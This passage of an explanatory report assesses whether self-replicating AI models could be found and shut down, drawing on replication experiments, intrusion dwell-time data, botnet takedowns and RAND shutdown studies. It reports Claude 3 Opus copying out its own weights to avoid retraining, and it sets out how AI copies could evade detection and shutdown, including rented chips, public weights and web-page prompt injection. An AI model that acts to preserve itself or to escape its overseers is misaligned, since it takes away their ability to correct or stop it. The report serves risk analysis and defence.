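Security specialists outside Palisade accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to a defended network. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the outcome to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought the models' size would make them easy to detect, since an intruder would send 100 GB across the company network for every machine it entered.

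In Palisade's paper, Air and colleagues concede most of the first point. They write that their targets lacked the protections of real deployments and that real web applications rarely leave login details where these targets did. They respond that models are getting better at breaking in anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is fair, but the 33 and 81 per cent figures are still weak evidence of the chance of success against a typical company. The Toronto worm study has the same limitation, because every machine on its network had a planted weakness and none ran defensive software.

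Air and colleagues have a better answer on noise, which is that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Those places also have the chips a large model needs, so O'Reilly's alarm would be least reliable on the machines most useful to such a worm. It would work well in an ordinary office, where nobody has a reason to copy 100 GB to a colleague's computer.

### The size objection

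One objection to comparing AI models to viruses is that it overlooks the most important difference, which is how much memory they need. A large model can take up 400 GB, about a billion times as much as the Slammer worm's 376 bytes, and has to fit into the memory of expensive chips to run.

Transfer time, the easiest part of the objection to check, is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 400 GB file contains 3.2 trillion bits, so it takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes, to transfer at one gigabit per second. The table assumes that nothing else is using the connection.

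| What is copied | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 3 microseconds | 30 microseconds |
| Text files defining an agent | 50 KB | 0.4 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Model with 9 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Model with 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as copied in the Palisade tests | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
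| A large model | 400 GB | 53 minutes | 8.9 hours |

Even a large model could spread quickly over fast connections. If each copy of a 400 GB model sent out one new copy at a time at 1 Gbit/s, the number of copies could at best double every 53 minutes, which is close to the pace of the Code Red worm. At 100 Mbit/s, each transfer would take about nine hours, and many home connections upload more slowly than that.

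Hardware is the stronger part of the objection. GLM-5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill 744 GB and need at least ten chips with 80 GB of memory. At half a byte each, they fill 372 GB and still need five. Few computers have that many such chips, and their owners tend to notice when someone else uses them. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

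### Ways around the size limit

Compressing a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. Guan and colleagues used a model compressed this way to fit on a single chip. But even a 4.5 GB model is about 12 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

Smaller models are a more serious answer because they are improving fast. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while a successor of the same size produced one in 4 of 31 runs. Air and colleagues note that the smaller models that succeeded can also run on high-end consumer graphics cards.

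*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a later study by Anthropic researchers, considered much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. GLM-5.2 (a later model in the GLM-5 series) and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. The tests were simplified and left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

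Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought that replicators small enough for such devices might follow soon after. Both forecasts are extrapolations from simplified tests. The two expected these replicators to spread slowly, doubling over days. With a doubling time of two days, defenders would have about 69 hours to stop each copy. That is plenty of time for a company's security team, but it may not help much with a television box that nobody monitors.

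An AI agent could rent computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the price of a chip that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The agent would have to earn or steal that money and get past the rental company's checks. The company could also close the account, which would give defenders an off switch they lack when the agent runs on stolen computers.

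An agent does not have to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because they are public. In some Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested this. Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model, which would slow down copies that relied on the site, but it could not delete the file from computers that already had it.

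### What a self-sustaining population would need

Keeping a population of AI copies running takes much more than making one copy. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. The table divides this threat into steps and gives the evidence on each up to late 2026.

| What the agents need | What researchers have shown | What nobody has shown |
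|---|---|---|
| Weights | Agents can copy or download open-weight models | A leading closed model spreading its own weights |
| Computing power | Agents can take over machines with planted flaws | Agents finding enough suitable machines on the internet, or paying for them over months |
| Working copies | Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both produced them | Small models doing this reliably on cheap home devices |
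| Further generations | Three steps in one test and up to seven generations in another | Growth beyond a network that researchers had prepared |
| Survival | The Toronto worm could redirect its questions when a machine became unavailable | Copies outlasting defenders who hunt for them |

Finding machines is probably the biggest gap. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have the right chips and are reachable and easy to break into, but they did not test this. Guan and colleagues point out that millions of chips of the classes they used have shipped, but most of those are in data centres behind some kind of protection.

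Somebody or something also has to start the process, and people did so in every one of these experiments. AISI had seen no evidence by December 2025 of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although AI agents got out of a test environment in July 2026. A model can try to copy out its own weights under contrived conditions. In a staged experiment from 2024, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Whether models start replicating on their own matters less than it may seem, because a criminal who wants an AI worm can launch one.

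### How far completeness is at risk

Completeness, the requirement that every copy stops, is easiest to meet for the most capable closed models. They need a lot of scarce hardware, only a few organisations hold the weights, and no experiment has shown one of them spreading itself. A developer is more likely to lose track of a copy through theft than through the model spreading itself. It is also easy to stop every copy of a small program that depends on such a model, as long as the provider can recognise the program.

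Nobody can promise to stop every copy of an open-weight model, even without a worm, because too many people have the files and any of them can start a new copy. Defenders can still hope to stop all the copies that are running in one place or doing one kind of harm. Segmentation and monitoring make that realistic inside a well-run company, and the slow spread of the Toronto worm suggests defenders would often have time to act.

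The prospect is worse for poorly secured home devices. A small model on such a device would do less damage than a leading one, but it would not need a data centre, and its copies would be scattered among owners who might never learn they had one. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

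## Hidden intrusions and late detection

Defenders may have 12 seconds to stop each copy of a program, as with Slammer, or 69 hours, as with a slow replicator on home devices. This time starts when the copy begins to run, but defenders cannot act until they detect it. In ordinary computer security, detection usually takes days or weeks, and sometimes years. NotPetya's carrier sat unnoticed on a Maersk server for five days, which is comparatively short.

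### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases the company investigated in 2025, but this varied with who discovered the intrusion.

| Who discovered the intrusion | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
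|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days |

The long-term trend is encouraging. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015, 56 in 2019 and a low of 10 in 2023, which matches the figure Air and colleagues cited. It has since risen to 11 and then 14.

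Better detection explains some of the fall in dwell time. Organisations that found intruders themselves took a median of 56 days in 2015 and nine in 2025. But ransomware probably explains some of it too, because the attackers announce themselves once they have finished. According to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. A seven-day dwell time that ends in a ransom note is not a success for the defenders, because the attacker has usually done the damage by then. *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft* (Tarre, 2026) reports on an ExtraHop survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders, in which 49 per cent of ransomware victims detected the attack only after the attackers had stolen data. ExtraHop is a security company that sells detection products, so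 it has an interest in the finding.

Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody found and asked it to investigate. Its figures omit intruders who are still hidden, which makes the median time to detection too low, and minor break-ins that a company's own staff handled quickly, which makes it too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What the median hides

A median gives little information about the slowest cases, which matter most for a threat that is trying to stay hidden. In 2025, 41.5 per cent of Mandiant's cases were detected within a week, but about 38 per cent went undetected for more than a month and nearly 12 per cent for more than six months. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities, several of whom had gone undetected for more than a year.

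The break-in at SolarWinds, a Texas software company, shows how intruders can stay hidden for months. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their own networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company's systems by September 2019. They spent that autumn testing whether they could alter Orion's code unnoticed, and in February 2020 they added a hidden entrance to it, called SUNBURST. From 26 March SolarWinds unknowingly sent SUNBURST to customers in ordinary, digitally signed updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed one.

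SUNBURST waited up to two weeks on each network before doing anything. The intruders then chose which victims to pursue, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them. The US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, but the investigators it called in did not recognise the intrusion. FireEye, a security company, finally caught the intruders after its staff asked an employee about a second phone registered to the employee's account. FireEye traced the break-in to Orion and went public on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first infected update and about 15 months after the intruders had got into SolarWinds.

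Any customer could have switched Orion off at any time in those nine months, but they had no reason to because the program was working normally and came from a trusted supplier.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, stayed hidden even longer. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed it on 24 May 2023. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It spent more than 300 days inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which learned of the intrusion from an FBI phone call in November 2023.

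Volt Typhoon did no visible damage that would have prompted a search. The agencies concluded that it was getting into position to disrupt infrastructure during a future crisis. It relied mainly on stolen logins and administrative tools that were already installed, so there was little malicious software to find or switch off. Switching off the tools would have stopped the victims' own administrators from working.

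### What delay costs

For a threat that copies itself, the cost of delay is easy to calculate. If the number of copies doubles every d days and nobody notices for D days, one copy becomes

2^(D/d)

copies. The table applies this to some of Mandiant's medians, rounded to whole copies.

| Days before detection | Doubling every day | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (found internally, 2025) | 512 | 23 | 2 |
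| 11 (all cases, 2024) | 2,048 | 45 | 3 |
| 14 (all cases, 2025) | 16,384 | 128 | 4 |
| 25 (found by an outsider, 2025) | 33,554,432 | 5,793 | 12 |

If a threat starts as one copy and doubles daily, the rise in the median detection time from 11 to 14 days multiplies the number of copies by eight. Halving the delay reduces the number to its square root, so detection after seven days instead of 14 leaves 128 copies to find instead of 16,384. If the threat doubles weekly, the same improvement only reduces the number from four copies to two.

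These numbers are not forecasts. Growth slows as a threat runs out of targets, and the AI worm that Guan and colleagues built grew linearly at first. Most of the intruders in Mandiant's figures were people trying to avoid detection, and a program that doubled every day would probably attract attention sooner than they did.

Delay is dangerous even when nothing copies itself. Many criminals now specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which does the serious damage. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and this hand-off was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group may not start work at once. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the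 first infection and the second group's earliest activity. That group later destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware across its servers.

Late detection also means that the record of what happened is lost. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies a hidden way in, lasted 393 days on average. In an intrusion that long, the logs that would show how the intruder got in are deleted about ten months before anyone looks for them. Without those logs, responders cannot tell how far the intrusion spread, so they do not know what to switch off.

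### Why no program can recognise every virus

Detection is difficult partly for a mathematical reason. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined the computer virus as a research subject and proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus.

He argued by contradiction, and *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out the steps. Suppose a perfect detector, D, correctly labels any program "virus" or "not a virus". Someone could then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself. If D labels CV "virus", CV never infects another program, so D was wrong. If D labels CV "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so D was wrong again. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

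This result rules out a detector that makes no mistakes on any possible program, but it doesn't establish how well a detector can do on the programs people actually run. CV evades only the detector it was built around, and a second detector might catch it easily. Once researchers have a sample of a virus, they can usually write a test that recognises it, which is how antivirus software has worked for decades. A detector can even catch every virus if its owner accepts false alarms, because it can flag every program.

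Changing the question also helps. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a form of risk assessment that a program can carry out correctly for a large class of program behaviours. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because defenders can redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice. Cohen's theorem means that any general-purpose detector will miss some threats, raise some false alarms, or both, but it does not show that monitoring an AI system must fail.

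### Rare intrusions and false alarms

False alarms turn out to be the bigger problem, because intrusions are rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 on a network is malicious. A detector flags 99 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, which sounds very good. The probability that a flagged session really is malicious is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

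or about 1 per cent. In a million sessions, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent sessions. Whoever reads the alerts has to find 99 real intrusions among 10,098 warnings.

Axelsson (2000) works through the same numbers using the example of a medical test for a rare disease, and admits that the result surprised him. An earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), concludes that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance. In the intrusion example, a detector that caught all 100 malicious sessions would still be right in only about 1 per cent of its alerts. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to flag only about 1 innocent session in 10,000.

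Combining signals is a more practical improvement. If a second detector with the same error rates checks only the flagged sessions, it also flags about 98 of the 99 real intrusions but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so roughly half of the remaining alerts are genuine. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. They often won't, because an employee doing something unusual but harmless may trigger both.

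By the same arithmetic, a kill switch triggered automatically by the first detector would go off about 10,000 times per million sessions, and about 99 per cent of those shutdowns would be disruptive mistakes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding.

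Mandiant gives the opposite advice. Attackers now hand over access to other attackers within seconds, so it advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. Both positions make sense if the first response causes little disruption. A company can cut off one laptop on weak evidence, as Maersk's systems did after NotPetya, and reconnect it an hour later, but shutting down its whole network would be too disruptive to justify on the same evidence. A single switch that shuts everything down is therefore badly suited to the early stage of an intrusion, when the signs are weakest and stopping the intruder would do the most good.

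AI agents pose a problem similar to Volt Typhoon. An agent works with accounts and tools its operator gave it, so a harmful step may look much like part of its assigned job. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can record everything it does, an advantage most victims of espionage lack. Somebody still has to notice what the records show, and OpenAI missed warnings in its 2026 incident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

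### Ways back in

Detecting an intruder does not reveal every way the intruder has set up to keep access, and one overlooked account or hidden program can be enough to let them return. Switching off the machine that raised the alarm therefore often achieves little.

SUNBURST had a kill switch. Like WannaCry, it contacted an internet domain, and it shut itself down if the domain resolved to certain IP addresses. In December 2020 FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy used this to disable SUNBURST wherever it was still making contact. FireEye warned that this would not remove the intruders from networks where they had other ways in, and in the cases it had investigated, they had moved quickly to set these up. Stopping WannaCry stopped the attack because the program spread by itself, but the intruders who used SUNBURST could stay in a network without it once they had another way in.

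Restarting a machine doesn't reliably remove an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that spies install the BRICKSTORM malware on network equipment such as routers, where it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. These devices have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so responders may find few traces to confirm an intrusion or show how far it extends.

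Responders have to find every foothold, and that gets harder as the number grows. If an intruder has n footholds and responders find each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is pⁿ. With ten footholds and a 90 per cent chance of finding each, it is about 35 per cent. Raising p to 99 per cent brings it to about 90 per cent. In practice the finds are not independent, since one stolen account often leads investigators to the next, but a search that is likely to find any given foothold can still easily miss at least one of ten.

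### Disconnecting at once or looking first

These odds are the main reason responders often try to map an intrusion before they act on it. If they remove three of an intruder's ten footholds, he learns that they are looking for him. He can then return through one of the other seven, change his methods to avoid the signs they have learned to recognise, or destroy evidence and data before they find the remaining footholds.

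In 2020 CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on investigating intrusions, which lists common mistakes. One is starting to fix affected systems before preserving the evidence on them, which can destroy data and alert the intruder. Others are blocking the intruder's known addresses or resetting passwords too early. The agencies also warn against treating the symptoms without finding the root cause, which leaves responders chasing the same intruder from machine to machine.

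NIST's 2012 guide says that delaying containment to watch an intruder is dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets an intrusion continue may also be liable if the attacker uses its machines against somebody else. The guide tells organisations to decide case by case, weighing the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, the services they have to keep running and how well each containment measure would work.

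CISA tells ransomware victims to isolate affected systems immediately and, if several parts of the network appear to be affected, to take the network offline at the switches instead of disconnecting computers one by one. It still advises them to coordinate the disconnections and to communicate by telephone or other separate channels, because attackers who notice a piecemeal response may spread further or launch the ransomware everywhere before the network goes down.

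The right choice depends mostly on how fast the threat is moving. NotPetya crossed Maersk's network in seven minutes, too fast for anyone to map its spread. If a spy has been reading email for a year, another week of observation may do little extra harm and make a complete removal much more likely. But responders often don't know which kind of intruder they have. Volt Typhoon looked like the patient kind, but its apparent purpose was sabotage, and the agencies could not know when the sabotage would begin.

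Switching off a compromised computer can destroy evidence, because its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. That memory can hold the list of running programs, open network connections, encryption keys, and malicious software that was never saved to the disk. Disconnecting the computer from the network but leaving it powered on keeps most of this available for investigators. CISA therefore tells ransomware victims to power machines down only if they cannot disconnect them. Disconnection is not always safe either, as shown by NIST's example of the malicious process that wiped the drive when it lost contact.

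CISA issued an emergency order on SolarWinds on 13 December 2020, the day the intrusion became public. Federal agencies with the necessary expertise first had to copy the memory or operating systems of the machines running Orion as evidence. All affected agencies then had to disconnect those machines or power them down immediately. CISA also told them to treat every machine that Orion had monitored as compromised, and to assume that the intruders had set up further ways in.

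Disconnecting Orion closed the known entrance within days, but getting the intruders out took far longer. In May 2021, five months after the order, CISA was still publishing instructions for removing them from the worst-affected agencies. Under the instructions, an agency had to work out what the intruders had reached, then disconnect its whole network from the internet for three to five days.

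## Threats that run on other people's computers

US agencies could disconnect Orion because it ran on their own machines. But many threats run on machines that their victims neither own nor control, and noticing these threats early doesn't by itself let anyone switch them off.

### Whose machine it is

When an intruder is inside a company's own network, as at Maersk, the company owns the computers the threat runs on. Unplugging them may be slow and expensive, but the intruder can't use any computer the company unplugs in time.

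Unplugging the victim's machine does not stop an attack from outside. If thousands of hijacked computers flood an online shop with traffic, the shop can unplug its server to protect it, but this also closes the shop. The hijacked computers keep running, and their controller can point them at another target. Hugging Face was an outside victim in the OpenAI incident of 2026.

A dangerous model may also run on a stranger's hardware without attacking anyone in particular. It might write malware or run frauds on rented chips in another country. People worried about it can take their own computers offline, which may well keep the model out of them but won't stop it from running elsewhere. To stop it, they need help from the hardware's owner or from someone with authority over the owner. The history of botnets gives some idea of how long that help takes to arrange.

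### How botnets outlast their servers

A botnet's controller needs a way to send orders to the infected computers. The simplest is a server whose address is written into the malicious software. Defenders can cut the controller off by seizing that server or blocking its address, so botnet authors have looked for ways to send orders that don't depend on one fixed server or address.

A botnet's controller can keep changing the domain name that infected computers contact for orders. The malicious software contains a formula that produces a new list of names every day. The controller runs the same formula, registers one of the names and waits for the infected computers to contact it. If defenders take that name away, the controller can use another one the next day. A botnet can also use peer-to-peer control, in which infected computers pass orders and updates directly to one another without a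 central server.

### Conficker and the race for domain names

The Conficker worm used both methods. It appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected computer tried 250 domain names a day, under five endings such as .com and .org at first, and under eight from the end of December.

Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate future names and register them before the author did. Hutchins stopped WannaCry with one registration, but Conficker required 250 every day for as long as the infected computers existed. Registering the names also gave defenders less power than it gave Hutchins. They could keep the author from giving orders, but they couldn't order the computers to delete the worm, because it accepted only updates signed with its author's secret key (Piscitello,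 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*).

At first a few researchers registered Conficker's domain names by hand, and a small company called Support Intelligence paid for many of them itself. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, for help with the fees. Six days later ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several registries, which run domain endings, met in Atlanta and agreed on a plan. Only three companies ran the five endings Conficker originally used, which made coordination much easier. China's registry also had to take part, and agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, almost twelve weeks after the worm appeared. By then it had registered all the names Conficker would use for the next ten days.

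Later that month the author released a version that would produce 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings, starting on 1 April. The defenders had less than three weeks to organise registries in more than 100 countries, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries. SecurityWeek pointed out that these countries' registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and are often subject to local laws. Some wanted a court order before blocking anything. The list of names changed every day, so even one day's delay could let the author reach the infected computers.

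The author also needed only one unblocked name to reach thousands of computers. Each computer with the new version tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that defenders missed could reach about 1 per cent of those computers in a day, or 10,000 out of a million. If defenders blocked 99 per cent of the names, the author would still have 500 to choose from. With the older versions, a missed name could reach an even larger share, because each computer tried the whole list of 250. In March the group overlooked two names, on different days, and more computers upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all.

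Most registries cooperated, and the group blocked most of the names. But the new version could also be controlled peer-to-peer, so blocking the names mattered less. In April the author issued an update that could pass from one infected computer to another, and used it to install fake antivirus software.

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group, and nearly all of them thought they had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, but Conficker never did the large-scale damage that people feared. They considered their biggest failure to be the computers that stayed infected, which they had no power to clean. In October 2009, eight months after the group formed, about seven million computers still had one of the worm's first three versions.

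### The seizure and return of Emotet

Emotet was a botnet that spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. It depended on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of those servers in an operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that the investigation had taken two years.

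Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how the police took the network down from the inside. They redirected the infected computers to servers under police control instead of only disconnecting the criminals' servers. German police then used the channel Emotet's owners had built for commanding these machines to send out a program that removed Emotet on 25 April. This let them clean computers they could never have visited one by one. The Conficker group could not send such a program without the author's key.

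Emotet was back within ten months. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) records that new infected emails began to appear on 15 November. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) explains that the operators rebuilt it through another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet had once done the same for TrickBot. The police had arrested two people in January, but somebody still had the software and a way to distribute it.

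TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020, when a group of companies removed 94 per cent of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. The Emotet operation was still worthwhile because it kept a major criminal service offline for most of a year, but preparing it took more than twice as long as its effects lasted.

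### Copies that a developer's switch doesn't reach

An AI developer can halt a model on its own servers and refuse requests from customers. It may be able to ask a cloud company to stop machines the developer rents. These measures don't affect a copy that somebody else is running.

| How the copy is running | Who could stop it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| From open weights, on a private computer | The computer's owner | Nobody has a complete list of the copies |
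| From stolen weights | The thief, or whoever provides the thief's hardware | The developer may not know about the theft or where the file went |
| On rented chips | The rental company | It has to identify the right customer, who can move to a competitor |
| In a foreign data centre | The data centre's owner or that country's government | They may refuse, or may need a court order first |

These difficulties can add up. Someone could steal a model and rent chips under a false name in a country with slow courts. The developer would then have to discover the theft, trace the copy and persuade a foreign company to shut it down. Meanwhile, the thief could start another copy elsewhere.

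People also alter open models. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested agents built on several models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen modified to remove its safety training. They chose it because it was the most popular model of its kind on Hugging Face. If Alibaba switched off every Qwen model on its own servers, anyone who had downloaded this version could still run it.

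Developers cannot easily give a model the kind of check that stopped WannaCry. The instruction to contact a server would normally have to be in the software that runs the weights, and anyone with the weights can use different software. Developers also have no ready equivalent of Emotet's uninstaller, because someone running a private copy of a model does not have to let it accept the developer's commands.

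The comparison with botnets is weaker for the largest models. Conficker ran on millions of ordinary office and home computers, whereas the chips for a leading AI model are mostly in a few conspicuous data centres. A government looking for a copy of such a model would have far fewer places to search than the Conficker group did. It could also make agreements with the main cloud companies in advance, much as ICANN created an emergency procedure for registries after Conficker.

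Finding a data centre doesn't give anyone authority over it, however. If a rival government ran a stolen model in its own data centre, the developer couldn't turn it off, even though satellites might show where the building was. The botnet comparison fits small models better, since the model that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade tests could run on a single data-centre chip.

### RAND's options for a worldwide shutdown

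If no single owner can stop a dangerous AI, a government might try to disable the infrastructure the AI depends on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (November 2025), considers three ways of doing this. Vermeer is the scientist who called a local cutoff trivial, but here he assumes that the AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He looks only at measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global effect, and leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

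The most drastic option is an electromagnetic pulse, which the United States could produce by detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But one detonation would produce a strong pulse, more than three quarters of the maximum, over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. The results would also be very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have good shielding. The attack could do more damage to the power and communications systems that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer thinks cutting the power to known data centres would probably be better wherever possible.

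Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt it.

- The companies that run the main long-distance networks could all stop announcing the routes that data should take. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and most are probably outside the country.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, could turn them off. There are 12 operators, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could avoid domain names altogether by using numerical addresses.
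- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such meeting places. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these would greatly harm hospitals, banks and other services that depend on the internet. Even a complete shutdown would only stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove them from each computer, and organise that work without the internet. Sites quarantined during the Morris worm outbreak had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

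Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. One type of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He considers these tools relatively more promising, partly because a rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power on scattered devices while defenders could use entire data centres. But nobody has built them, and a program able to beat a rogue AI might need so much freedom that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer would ideally put a kill switch in the spreading program, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

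Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together and concentrate on prevention. His analysis is exploratory, covers an extreme case, and tested none of the options. It gives little reason to doubt that people can shut down a model in a known building, but it suggests that nobody should count on a global switch if they miss the chance to use a local one.

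### Deciding whom to act against

A government may also not know who or what is attacking it. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times from spring 2025 with 11 to 14 participants each time, including current and former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that were outside anyone's control and spreading around the world.

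In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so blaming the wrong party could rule out the right response.

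The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A similar step helped the Conficker group, which blocked domain names without knowing who had written the worm. Nobody had publicly identified the author by the time The Rendon Group finished its study in 2010.

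Participants in the four role-playing exercises thought the government had little ability to turn off dangerous vehicles, robots and industrial systems, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Four exercises cannot predict what a real government would do, and the scenario was designed to be alarming. But the participants' doubts deserve some weight, because some of them had held the jobs they were playing.

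### Stopping an agent from the outside

An outsider may be able to stop an agent without access to the computer it runs on. Agents read web pages as they work, and some treat text on a page as an instruction. Criminals use this weakness to hijack agents. Lee, Kim and Park built KillBench, a set of tests, to find out whether a website's owner could use it to stop a malicious agent.

They gave agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws, and placed a stopping message on the second page each agent visited. They compared four kinds of message. The first three were a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer crime laws, and a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that would lead the model to decide for itself that its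 task was illegitimate.

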